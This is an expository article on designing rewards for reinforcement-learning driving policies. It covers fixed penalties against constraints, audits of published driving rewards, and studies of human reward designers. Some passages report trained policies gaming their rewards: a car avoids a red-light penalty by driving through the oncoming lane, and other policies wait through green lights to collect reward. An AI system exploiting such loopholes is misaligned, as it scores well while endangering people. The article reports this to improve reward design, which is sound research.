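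The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x for a fixed weight c. This curve is concave between 0 and π/2, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the risk of 1 exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where there is no risk but the delay reaches its maximum of 1. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no weight gives the constrained solution, x ≈ 0.52. The Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem is ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 here, and using it as the weight gives twice the permitted risk.

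This does not contradict the zero duality gap, because the example does not allow mixtures. A driver who used x = 0 on half of all drives and x = π/2 on the other half would have an average risk of 0.5 and an average delay of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. With mixtures, the problem becomes the fast and slow example, with a penalty weight of 1. The cosine example applies where the designer needs a single behaviour that stays within the limit every time, which is probably closer to what a passenger means. It also fits the lists of fixed actions in Lindner and colleagues' simulator, where even the best penalty weight for each scenario produced less reward than the constraint.

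Ramirez and colleagues conclude that the penalised and constrained problems are not equivalent in general. They also argue that finding a usable weight can take many training runs. To train a network in which half the parameters were zero, a systematic search over penalty weights took seven full training runs. In another test, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude brought the average within a percentage point of that target. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. A method that adjusted the weight during training, tested with the same 20 values as step sizes, hit the target for 15 of them with 84% accuracy. The fixed weight that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between two of the weights might well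 have found a good one.

Their remaining argument is about accountability. A fixed penalty lets the system give up a requirement in exchange for reward elsewhere, and leaves no stated limit that others can check the result against.

They limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that fixed weights are often an adequate baseline, and that in convex problems the correct multiplier recovers the constrained solution. Constrained training can also be difficult, since the simplest version of the method they recommend fails to converge on their cosine example, and they had to damp the adjustments to the weight. None of their experiments involves a car or a robot. They argue that thresholds carry over between tasks better than weights do, but they base this on what a threshold means and did not measure it.

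They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the violation. In the fast and slow example, a designer could subtract 10 for each unit by which the average cost exceeds 1. This penalty selects the right mixture in all five rows of the table, because 10 is above every λ* there. So a fixed weight can carry over if the penalty includes the threshold. But the penalty then depends on an average over many drives, so no reward for a single step can express it.

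### The case for keeping the weight

Everything so far has treated the limit as what people want. A defender of fixed weights can reject that starting point, with an argument that runs as follows:

1. People's preferences about drives are consistent enough for a single reward function to represent them.
2. The preferences concern what happens on a drive, so they stay the same when the road or the vehicle changes.
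3. The reward function contains every outcome that matters, each with its true weight.
4. The car maximises the expected return in the new scenario.
5. Therefore, if the car chooses differently in the new scenario, the new choice is the one people prefer.

If a close pass is exactly as bad as losing 3 units of reward, λ should stay at 3 in both scenarios. When fast driving earns 16, it is worth 16 − 6 = 10 after subtracting the harm, while the mixture of fast and slow driving that meets the limit is worth 10 − 3 = 7. When fast driving earns 7, slow driving is worth 4 and the mixture only 2.5. The constrained car wrongly chooses the mixture both times, and changing λ to 6 or 1.5 to match it would introduce an error. A fixed limit also does not allow for the greater risk people accept when more is at stake, as with an ambulance.

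*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful support for the idea that preferences stay the same across scenarios. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. The paper defines a goal as a ranking of possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles between them. The definition does not refer to the environment, which only determines which histories can occur. A reward function that represents such a ranking is unique up to its scale, so its relative weights are correct on every road.

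### Which preferences a single reward can express

They prove that a reward of this kind exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Completeness requires that every pair of options be ranked, with ties allowed. Transitivity forbids cycles. Independence requires that if one drive is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third drive. Continuity requires that for a good, a middling and a bad drive, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Temporal γ-indifference requires that adding the same first step to the start of two drives keeps their order and multiplies the difference between them by a factor of at most 1, which may depend on that step.

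Some ordinary preferences fail these tests. A passenger who tolerates two hard stops but not a third violates the fifth axiom, because the harm of a stop depends on the earlier ones. The designer can fix this fairly easily by letting the reward depend on the number of stops so far. Completeness fails if people have no fixed view on how a cyclist's safety compares with a passenger's time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) similarly finds rewards most suitable when all outcomes share a unit such as time, money or energy. A delivery firm, for example, can compare fuel with drivers' wages in money. The same paper observes that designers often have to change reward values when the environment changes.

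Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on average cost can violate both independence and continuity, and the fast and slow drives illustrate both violations. Under the limit of 1, slow driving is acceptable and fast driving is not, so slow driving ranks higher. Mixing each option evenly with slow driving reverses this order. Slow driving mixed with itself still earns 4, while the even mixture of fast and slow driving meets the limit and earns 7, so independence fails. Continuity fails because the even mixture ranks above slow driving and fast driving ranks below it, yet no gamble between the even mixture and fast driving is exactly as good as slow driving. Any gamble that adds to the chance of fast driving exceeds the limit and is worse than slow driving, and without that extra chance the gamble is just the even mixture, which is better.

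A defender of rewards can fairly argue that the failure of independence is a defect of the limit, not of rewards. Under an average limit, a fast drive on Tuesday is acceptable because the car drove slowly on Monday, even though Monday's drive doesn't matter to a cyclist on the road on Tuesday. But a regulator who sets a collision rate for a whole fleet may want a limit that averages over drives in this way.

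A stricter rule, which ranks options by fewest close passes and uses reward only to break ties, satisfies independence but violates continuity. Dropping continuity also has a drawback. If a car applied the same kind of rule to collision risk, it would never drive, because every drive carries some risk. The rule makes sense for close passes only because the car can nearly always avoid them by waiting.

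Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar result without axioms. They show that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a rule combining several rewards only if that rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another is not equivalent to a weighted sum, except in three trivial cases: every policy meets the threshold, no policy can exceed it, or the two rewards already rank all policies alike. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of goals that includes constrained problems, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives a method for checking whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment.

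These results assume that the reward must rank all policies correctly. If the designer only needs one chosen policy to score highest, a suitable reward always exists, provided that the policy uses no randomness or memory. Skalse and Abate call this weaker requirement rather trivial. They prefer the stricter one because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly. The stricter requirement also matters when the scenario changes, because a reward written to single out one policy on one road may not rank policies correctly on another.

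Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts with constraints, though he still recommends work on single-reward methods because constrained methods can build on them. If preferences satisfy all five axioms, fixed weights can represent them in principle, but the designer may not have found the true weights. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient way to construct the reward from a person's preferences, but the person must answer consistently about gambles between whole histories. If a designer instead adjusts the weight until the car behaves well on the test roads, the resulting weight is weak evidence of how bad a close pass really is. In the original fast and slow scenario, every λ above 3 produces the same slow driving, so testing there cannot distinguish 3.1 from 30. If the scenario changes and speed becomes worth 16, for example, a car with λ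 = 3.1 drives fast every time, while one with λ = 30 still drives slowly.

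## Audits of published reward functions for driving

Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving to see how researchers choose reward weights. Thirteen came from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. The team studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details, because only one of the ten fully described its learning problem.

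"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies eight checks to published reward functions for driving. It counts failing any of the first five as a fault in the reward and failing any of the last three as a warning.

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Extra reward for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping |
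| Preference order | Two drives that people rank one way and the return ranks the other way | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference points | A crash rate that people would reject but the reward treats as worthwhile | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that raises its return | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about and no term measures | 10 of 10 failed |
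| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that the designer adjusted until training gave good results | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward or the learning problem | 9 of 10 failed |

The result for missing attributes depends heavily on judgement, because Knox and colleagues had to assume which attributes a driving reward should contain. The first three checks are more informative.

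### Paying for a way of driving

Reward shaping, such as extra reward for staying near the centre of the lane, can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is best. The best-known method for avoiding this, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, gives each state a score and adds reward only for changes in that score, so a car that drives in a circle gains no extra reward. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

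Knox and colleagues list what the shaping terms discouraged: leaving the centre of the lane (four papers), changing lanes, steering in any direction but straight ahead, and having the turn signal on. Each of these penalties makes sense on some roads. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, prevents pointless weaving on a quiet motorway, but if the driver in the next lane starts to swerve, it also discourages the car from moving further away. Researchers who used a lane-centring term in a racing game reported that their cars missed the best racing line partly because they always steered for the middle of the track.

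A 2018 reward function by Liang and colleagues subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. As Knox and colleagues apply it, it also subtracts 100 for each tenth of a second that the car overlaps the oncoming lane. If a pedestrian falls in front of the car, the function therefore subtracts 1,000 for a one-second swerve across the line, ten times the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. Swerving would usually still give the higher return, because a collision ends the drive and the car stops earning reward for speed. But this advantage shrinks as the car nears its destination.

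The outcomes people want can also conflict. The goal of saving fuel, for example, discourages hard acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this conflict is acceptable if the weights are right, because giving up some fuel for safety makes the drive better overall. Giving up safety for a better position in the lane raises the reward without improving the drive.

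### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer that the car stay parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten closely studied rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is one of the seven that score a crash above staying parked. It adds 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of added speed, and subtracts 2 if the car ends up fully outside its lane. Total collision damage subtracts 0.00002, which the car makes up by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes out of its lane at the halfway point scores about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while a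 parked car scores 0.

In the reward function that Wang and colleagues published in 2020, a term meant to encourage safety can outweigh the penalty for crashing. The car earns up to 7.5 per second for keeping its distance from other vehicles. On an open road it collects 225 in the 30 seconds before a crash, and the crash subtracts only 50.

These seven results show that researchers published weights without making a comparison that takes a few lines of arithmetic. They aren't evidence against fixed weights in general, because a larger collision penalty would correct the order in every case.

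### How many crashes a reward accepts

The third check asks how often a car could crash before its reward function favoured leaving it parked. Suppose a share p of drives succeed and the rest crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return of each kind of drive. Rearranging gives the number of successful drives per crash:

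p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

Each crash also comes with half a route of driving, so on a route of length D the break-even distance is

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × D

On a 10 km route where success earns 100, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50, driving and parking have equal expected returns at half a successful drive per crash. If crashes happen halfway along the route on average, that is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per crash. Any policy that crashes less than once every 10 km therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked.

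Only two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below the parked car and therefore had such a break-even point, at 0.11 km and 1.02 km per crash. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel roughly 2,000 km between crashes, about 2,000 times the stricter reward's break-even distance. They assumed that these drivers crash 37 times as often as sober drivers of the same age.

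These figures depend on guesses about route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. Knox and colleagues also add up rewards without discounting, whereas nearly all the papers discounted later rewards during training. But no reasonable change in the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

The formula also shows how a fixed weight can fail when the scenario changes. With the same returns of 100, 0 and −50, the break-even distance is 1 km per crash on a 1 km route and 100 km per crash on a 100 km route. A car that switches from 100 km routes to 1 km routes can crash a hundred times as often per kilometre and still score higher than a parked car. A designer can avoid this by rewarding each kilometre instead of each arrival.

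Waiting time has a similar effect, as with the car behind the cyclist. The reward with a break-even point of 1.02 km comes from a 2019 paper by Cai and colleagues on driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for each tenth of a second, so a car that stands still for the full 120 seconds earns −120. A success earns about −31 and a crash about −2,342. (The appendix lists −516 for the crash, but the formula and the 1.02 km break-even point both give −2,342.) If the car would have to stand still for 240 seconds instead of 120, the same weights give a break-even distance of 0.42 km.

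### A crash penalty of eight million

Suppose people want at least 800,000 km between crashes. On the 10 km route, the return X lost in a crash must satisfy

(X/100 + ½) × 10 = 800,000

which gives X = 7,999,950. A crash must cost about 8 million if a successful drive earns 100.

Such a penalty makes learning difficult. At the start of training, every policy crashes often. Even a policy that crashes on one drive in 1,000 has an expected return of about −7,900, while a parked car earns 0. Driving earns more than staying parked only when the car crashes less than once in about 80,000 drives, and a car that has learned to stay parked gets no practice. This is the main argument for lenient penalties, and it explains why researchers who wanted their cars to move at all ended up with such small ones.

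Knox and colleagues reply that no single lenient penalty suits all of training, because the penalty that discourages crashes without also discouraging driving depends on how well the car already drives. They suggest choosing the true penalty first, then starting training with a much smaller one and raising it as the policy improves. At a penalty of 50, driving earns more reward than parking if more than a third of drives succeed. Once the car manages 1,000 km between crashes, the penalty can rise to nearly 10,000. The smaller penalties are a temporary form of shaping, so they do not change which policy is best at the end. A good starting policy would also help. Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule and leave a demonstration to future work.

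The schedule resembles OpenAI's procedure for collision fines, except that the penalty stops rising at a value the designer chose in advance. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing that value by expressing every outcome in money, which lets people see and dispute how much weight a crash is given. If a successful 10 km ride is worth $10, the 800,000 km standard implies that avoiding a crash is worth about $800,000. This is roughly a fifteenth of the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death in 2020.

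### Weights found by trial and error

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at the result, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may explain why the audit found no blatant loopholes, since a designer who saw the car driving in circles would have changed the reward. But the process can also fit the reward to one simulator, one learning algorithm and one length of training, and the reward's effects under other conditions are unknown.

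Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error reward design in two cases: when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, and when the car's behaviour reveals something new about what people want. They knew of no research on the effects of this practice, but later experiments have tested it with people who design rewards.

### Rewards since the audit

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found much the same practices three years after the first version of the audit. Most of the reviewed rewards were plain sums, and many others used hand-tuned weights. Nine papers left out comfort. Two penalised hard braking, even though it can be needed to avoid a collision. Target speeds were often fixed regardless of traffic or weather. None of the reviewed papers adapted its reward to the driving context.

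The review is only partly independent evidence, because at least seven of its papers were also in the audit. It does not repeat the arithmetic of the preference and indifference checks, so it cannot show whether collision penalties have become more realistic. Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise the eight checks, arguing that looking for loopholes by hand is impractical in something as complex as driving. They suggest testing rewards automatically with software that generates dangerous scenarios. They also propose ranking rules by priority instead of weighting them, and switching between rewards as the driving task changes.

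A year later, the same researchers tried to design a better reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to keep the penalties for waiting from adding up to more than the penalty for a collision, which could lead a car to hit an obstacle rather than keep waiting. Their reward ranks its aims in levels and scales each term to a similar range. It adds a penalty for coming too close to other vehicles, based on the distance needed to stop in the worst case, and has no penalty for running out of time. But it is still a weighted sum, in which each level gets a quarter of the weight of the one above, and the researchers tuned the weight of 50 for collisions and arrivals by experiment.

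The original problem appears to remain under the published parameters. A separate term penalises any departure from a desired speed of 4 metres per second, so a stationary car loses 0.125 per step. The penalty for a very slow collision is 25, the same as for 200 steps of waiting. Whether the car ever waits that long depends on the length of the simulated drive.

In tests at simulated intersections without traffic lights, adding the risk term to the reward reduced collisions. At half the maximum traffic density, 19.6% of drives with the full reward ended in a collision, compared with 35.5% without the risk term. At full density, the figures were 38.8% and 62.7%. But the risk term made the car leave the road more often, on 12.8% of drives at full density compared with none without it. The collision rate with the full reward roughly doubled between the two densities, though this may not be due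 to the weights, because denser traffic is harder for any driver.

### Simple rewards and large-scale training

Other researchers have removed most of the reward terms. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example from an older shaped reward, which gave the car reward for matching a target speed. At a red light the target was zero, so a stationary car earned full reward. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to wait through the green for the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights. With longer green phases, the same reward might never have caused the problem.

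The replacement by Jaeger and colleagues pays only for progress, up to 100 points for the full route:

reward per step = (percentage of route completed in that step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors are 1 when the car drives well and lower when it breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive, and T subtracts 1 more point. The researchers describe this as treating collisions as hard constraints, but a collision still carries a finite penalty, equal to the remaining points plus one.

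This reward fails the preference check because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0. Suppose a broken-down lorry permanently blocks the lane with 10 points of the route left. Waiting earns nothing more, so trying to squeeze past has the higher expected return unless the chance of a crash exceeds 10 in 11, or about 91%. CARLA's main benchmark score has the same fault. It multiplies the completed share of the route by a factor that falls with each infraction, so a parked car scores zero and a car that crashes halfway scores more.

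Yet the resulting policy drove far better than earlier reinforcement-learning systems. It scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, compared with 22 for the best earlier one, and had about 85% fewer collisions with other vehicles. Much of the gain came from using 30 times as much training data. With equal data and each reward at its better training setting, the simple reward scored 38 and the shaped one 34. Training at the larger scale requires updating the policy from larger batches of experience, and with those batches the shaped reward's score fell to 2.

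A failed check therefore does not mean that a trained car will crash often. The highest possible return under the simple reward still comes from finishing the route without a collision, and a good policy can do that on most roads. The fault matters when the car cannot both keep going and stay safe, as behind the lorry. An audit can identify such situations before training, but it cannot show how often a car will meet them or what it will have learned to do there.

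Reading the reward also cannot reveal every cause of a crash. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the simulation. One reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and another added terms such as comfort and lane position. With either reward, the policies rarely caused collisions among copies of themselves. Among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model, their collision rate was about ten times as high with the simple reward, and the increase was even larger with the complex one. Both rewards penalised collisions in both kinds of traffic, so the increase looks more like a failure to generalise than the result of a misspecified reward.

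The check for missing attributes predicted behaviour better. On a standard planning benchmark, the policy with the simple reward scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with 95 for a rule-based planner.

Designers can also vary the weights at random during training, give them to the policy as an input, and choose a setting when the car is in use. This avoids retraining for each new set of weights, but somebody still has to choose them, and the choice is not always obvious. Distelzweig and colleagues found that their "cautious" setting caused slightly more collisions than the normal one, probably because hesitating in dense traffic is dangerous.

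Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy the car. For testing, they set nearly all the weights to their maximum. Each waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward, and a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2. On a drive with eight waypoints 50 metres apart, a success earns 2, a crash halfway earns −1 and a parked car earns roughly 0. The reward passes the preference check, but its break-even distance is only about 400 metres per crash.

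Sisask and colleagues left out a penalty for crossing stop lines because their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In the CARLA simulator, where a stop sign requires a full stop, the car often broke this rule. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, and in 24% the car gave way before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

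The reward penalised crossing the line at a red light, but on the map this line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Reading the formula without the map could not have revealed this loophole. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red. They have not yet found a general rule for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line, and they suggest learning that behaviour from human drivers.

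## Studies of people designing rewards

The audit by Knox and colleagues found that driving researchers generally adjust a reward until the trained behaviour looks right, and this seems to be common elsewhere too. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people a small design task with a known right answer, to test whether their rewards would still work after a change in the surroundings or the learning algorithm.

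### Trial and error in a grid world

The task, Hungry Thirsty, is played on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. A simulated animal has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty and then has to go back to the water. A good policy therefore alternates between the two corners.

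A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table compares the true score with the rewards that two participants designed.

| State of the animal | True score | Participant P23 | Participant P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
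| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The participants came from four US universities. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus. The food and water moved whenever a participant trained a new policy, so the reward function had to work for every layout.

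When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had the right optimal policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

P23's reward is one of those that fail in the second case. By a rough calculation, standing at the water and drinking earns about 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, the animal has a 73% chance of getting there before it is thirsty again, and regular trips to the food earn about 0.6 per step on average. If the food is nine steps away, the chance falls to 39% and the average to about 0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. P23 had remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could have this effect.

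The true score needs no adjustment between layouts, but the participants' substitute rewards did not carry over from one layout to another. This fits the argument for fixed weights, provided the reward is correct. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score, so the participants did not need substitutes, yet 97% of them added some form of reward shaping.

Booth and colleagues attribute most of the errors to how participants thought about the numbers. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned values to match. P25 did this, and the best policy under the resulting reward is to drink forever. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, so a small reward the animal can collect on every step may outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach. In driving, a small reward per second for keeping a distance can likewise outweigh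 a crash penalty.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

In the same game, Booth and colleagues ran a much larger test without people. They trained policies on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score each produced. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm, such as how heavily it discounts later rewards, and ranked them again. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

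One reward kept the animal fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the whole algorithm had similar effects. Across 107 rewards that participants wrote, agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Participants' final choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was right in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The study counted participants as overfitting if another reward they had tried did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, because participants only had to do well with the algorithm they had picked. But a company that tunes a reward with one algorithm and later retrains with another would face the same risk, even if the roads did not change.

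The study covers one toy problem, and an hour is a short time to design a reward. But it is more worrying that the problem had only four weights and a known answer, because a driving reward has more weights and their correct values aren't known.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers may write rewards that are right only for the situations they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to account for this in new situations. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment and infers which other rewards the designer might equally well have meant.

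Let w be the weights that the designer wrote, w\* the weights that express what the designer wants, and M the training environment. Let φ(w, M) be the feature totals of the behaviour that w would produce in M, on average. The product w\*·φ(w, M) is then the true return of that behaviour. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to write weights whose behaviour in M has a high true return:

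P(w | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · w\*·φ(w, M))

The number β sets how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer picks weights at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks the best ones. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood around:

P(w\* | w, M) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\*·φ(w, M)) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the prior probability that w\* is the true set of weights. Z(w\*) sums the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written, so that a candidate w\* does not become more probable just by assigning high reward to every behaviour.

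The standard example is a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass, and should prefer dirt. The designer tests the reward on a training map with only these terrains, but the robot later meets lava. No path on the training map crosses lava, so the lava total in φ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. Changing the lava weight in w\* therefore changes neither the exponential term nor Z, so the written reward is no evidence about lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally would use whatever lava weight that reward contains, perhaps zero.

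To act cautiously, the robot draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the path ξ whose return is best under the least favourable of them:

choose ξ to maximise the minimum, over the sampled weights w, of w·φ(ξ)

In an example with invented numbers, each step on dirt subtracts 1 from the return, and the sampled weights for each step on lava are 5, 0 and −20. A short path with four steps on dirt and two on lava has a worst-case return of −4 − 40 = −44. A detour of ten steps on dirt has a return of −10 under all three weights, so the robot takes the detour. If the robot had used the written lava weight of zero, the short path would have had a return of −4 and the robot would have crossed the lava.

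Maximising the worst case also requires choosing a zero point, because adding a constant to some of the sampled rewards can change which one is worst. For example, if the robot's starting position counts as zero and the reward is very uncertain, the robot stays where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the best results when they compared each path with the average behaviour from training.

In their simulations, where maps were 5% lava, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a direct indicator for each terrain. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The method still worked well if the reward depended directly on the measurements. It did much worse if a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The written reward was then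 no longer a weighted sum of the measurements, so the robot had to both find a weighted sum that matched the intended behaviour and estimate its own uncertainty.

The cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would also walk around a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases. No people took part in their experiments, and the researchers either picked the written rewards at random or set them by hand.

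### One reward per environment or one for all

If a written reward is only evidence about the environment it was written for, a designer does not need to find one reward that works everywhere. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward wᵢ for each environment Mᵢ and combined them by multiplying the likelihoods:

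P(w\* | all the written rewards) ∝ P(w\*) · P(w₁ | w\*, M₁) · … · P(wₙ | w\*, Mₙ)

In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to tune rewards for five grid worlds with different terrains. Each person did the task twice, once with a separate reward for each grid and once with a single reward for all five. The researchers showed them the path that a hidden true reward would produce and asked for a reward that produced the same path. They then tested the participants' rewards on 100 new grids and measured regret, the amount of true reward lost compared with the best possible path.

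In the second study, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The four weights were for the distances from the robot's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51% less time on average than designing a single reward, and led to 70% less regret in new environments. People also rated it much easier. Part of the gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work, so the researchers also applied the inference to the single rewards. This reduced their regret in the grid worlds, but the separate rewards still did better.

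Further grid-world studies, each with 80 people, showed when writing separate rewards helps. The advantage over a joint reward was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as the joint one. Regret was lower with separate rewards for three to nine environments, but the time saved was significant only with five environments.

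Ratner and colleagues gave participants the right path so that they could measure regret. They name this as a limitation, since people who design real rewards don't have that path. Their robot also planned with the average of the inferred weights instead of the worst case, so it was not especially cautious about anything missing from all the training environments. They mention a car whose designer worked in clear weather and never specified that it should slow down on wet roads, an omission that averaging would not reliably fix.

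### Searching for roads that expose a bad reward

Which environments should the designer look at? He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had a program choose them. After each version of the reward, the program works out which true weights are still plausible and then looks for the environment in which the designer's next answer would tell it most. It measures this as

information gain = H(w\* now) − expected H(w\* after the next answer)

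where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the plausible weights are spread. An environment scores highly if the weights still in question would lead the car to behave differently there. The designer watches what the current reward produces in it, revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

They tested the idea in a version of the highway simulator that Lindner and colleagues also adapted. The car had to merge into the leftmost lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. Its reward had six features: speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to cars, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. Varying the starting positions produced about 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for the final test, too many to check by hand.

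With simulated designers, the search led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked hardest because cars and cones were close by. In one environment it found, the reward made the car crash on a road with only two other cars. A designer who tested only crowded roads would have missed this failure.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the experts' true preferences, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, including those against colliding, speeding and driving off the road. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations on average when the search had chosen the environments.

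He and Dragan considered building the seven rules into the car as hard constraints but decided against it. Braking hard breaks the comfort rule but is justified when there is an accident ahead, and designers find such exceptions difficult to specify. The rules also miss bad driving such as tailgating. In several of the most useful environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any rule. Both are fair objections to this list of rules, but they are weaker against a constraint on collisions alone, which hardly needs an exception for comfort.

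The search can only propose environments that its simulator contains. If the car later drives on a kind of road that was not in the development set, the designer will have had no chance to correct the reward for it.

### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

The methods so far require somebody to judge behaviour after the robot has planned or trained with the reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a check that needs no new training. A person compares pairs of recorded drives or gambles between drives, the reward function ranks the same pairs by expected return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two agree:

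coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a car that earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although a person would rather stay parked. The reward orders the other five pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

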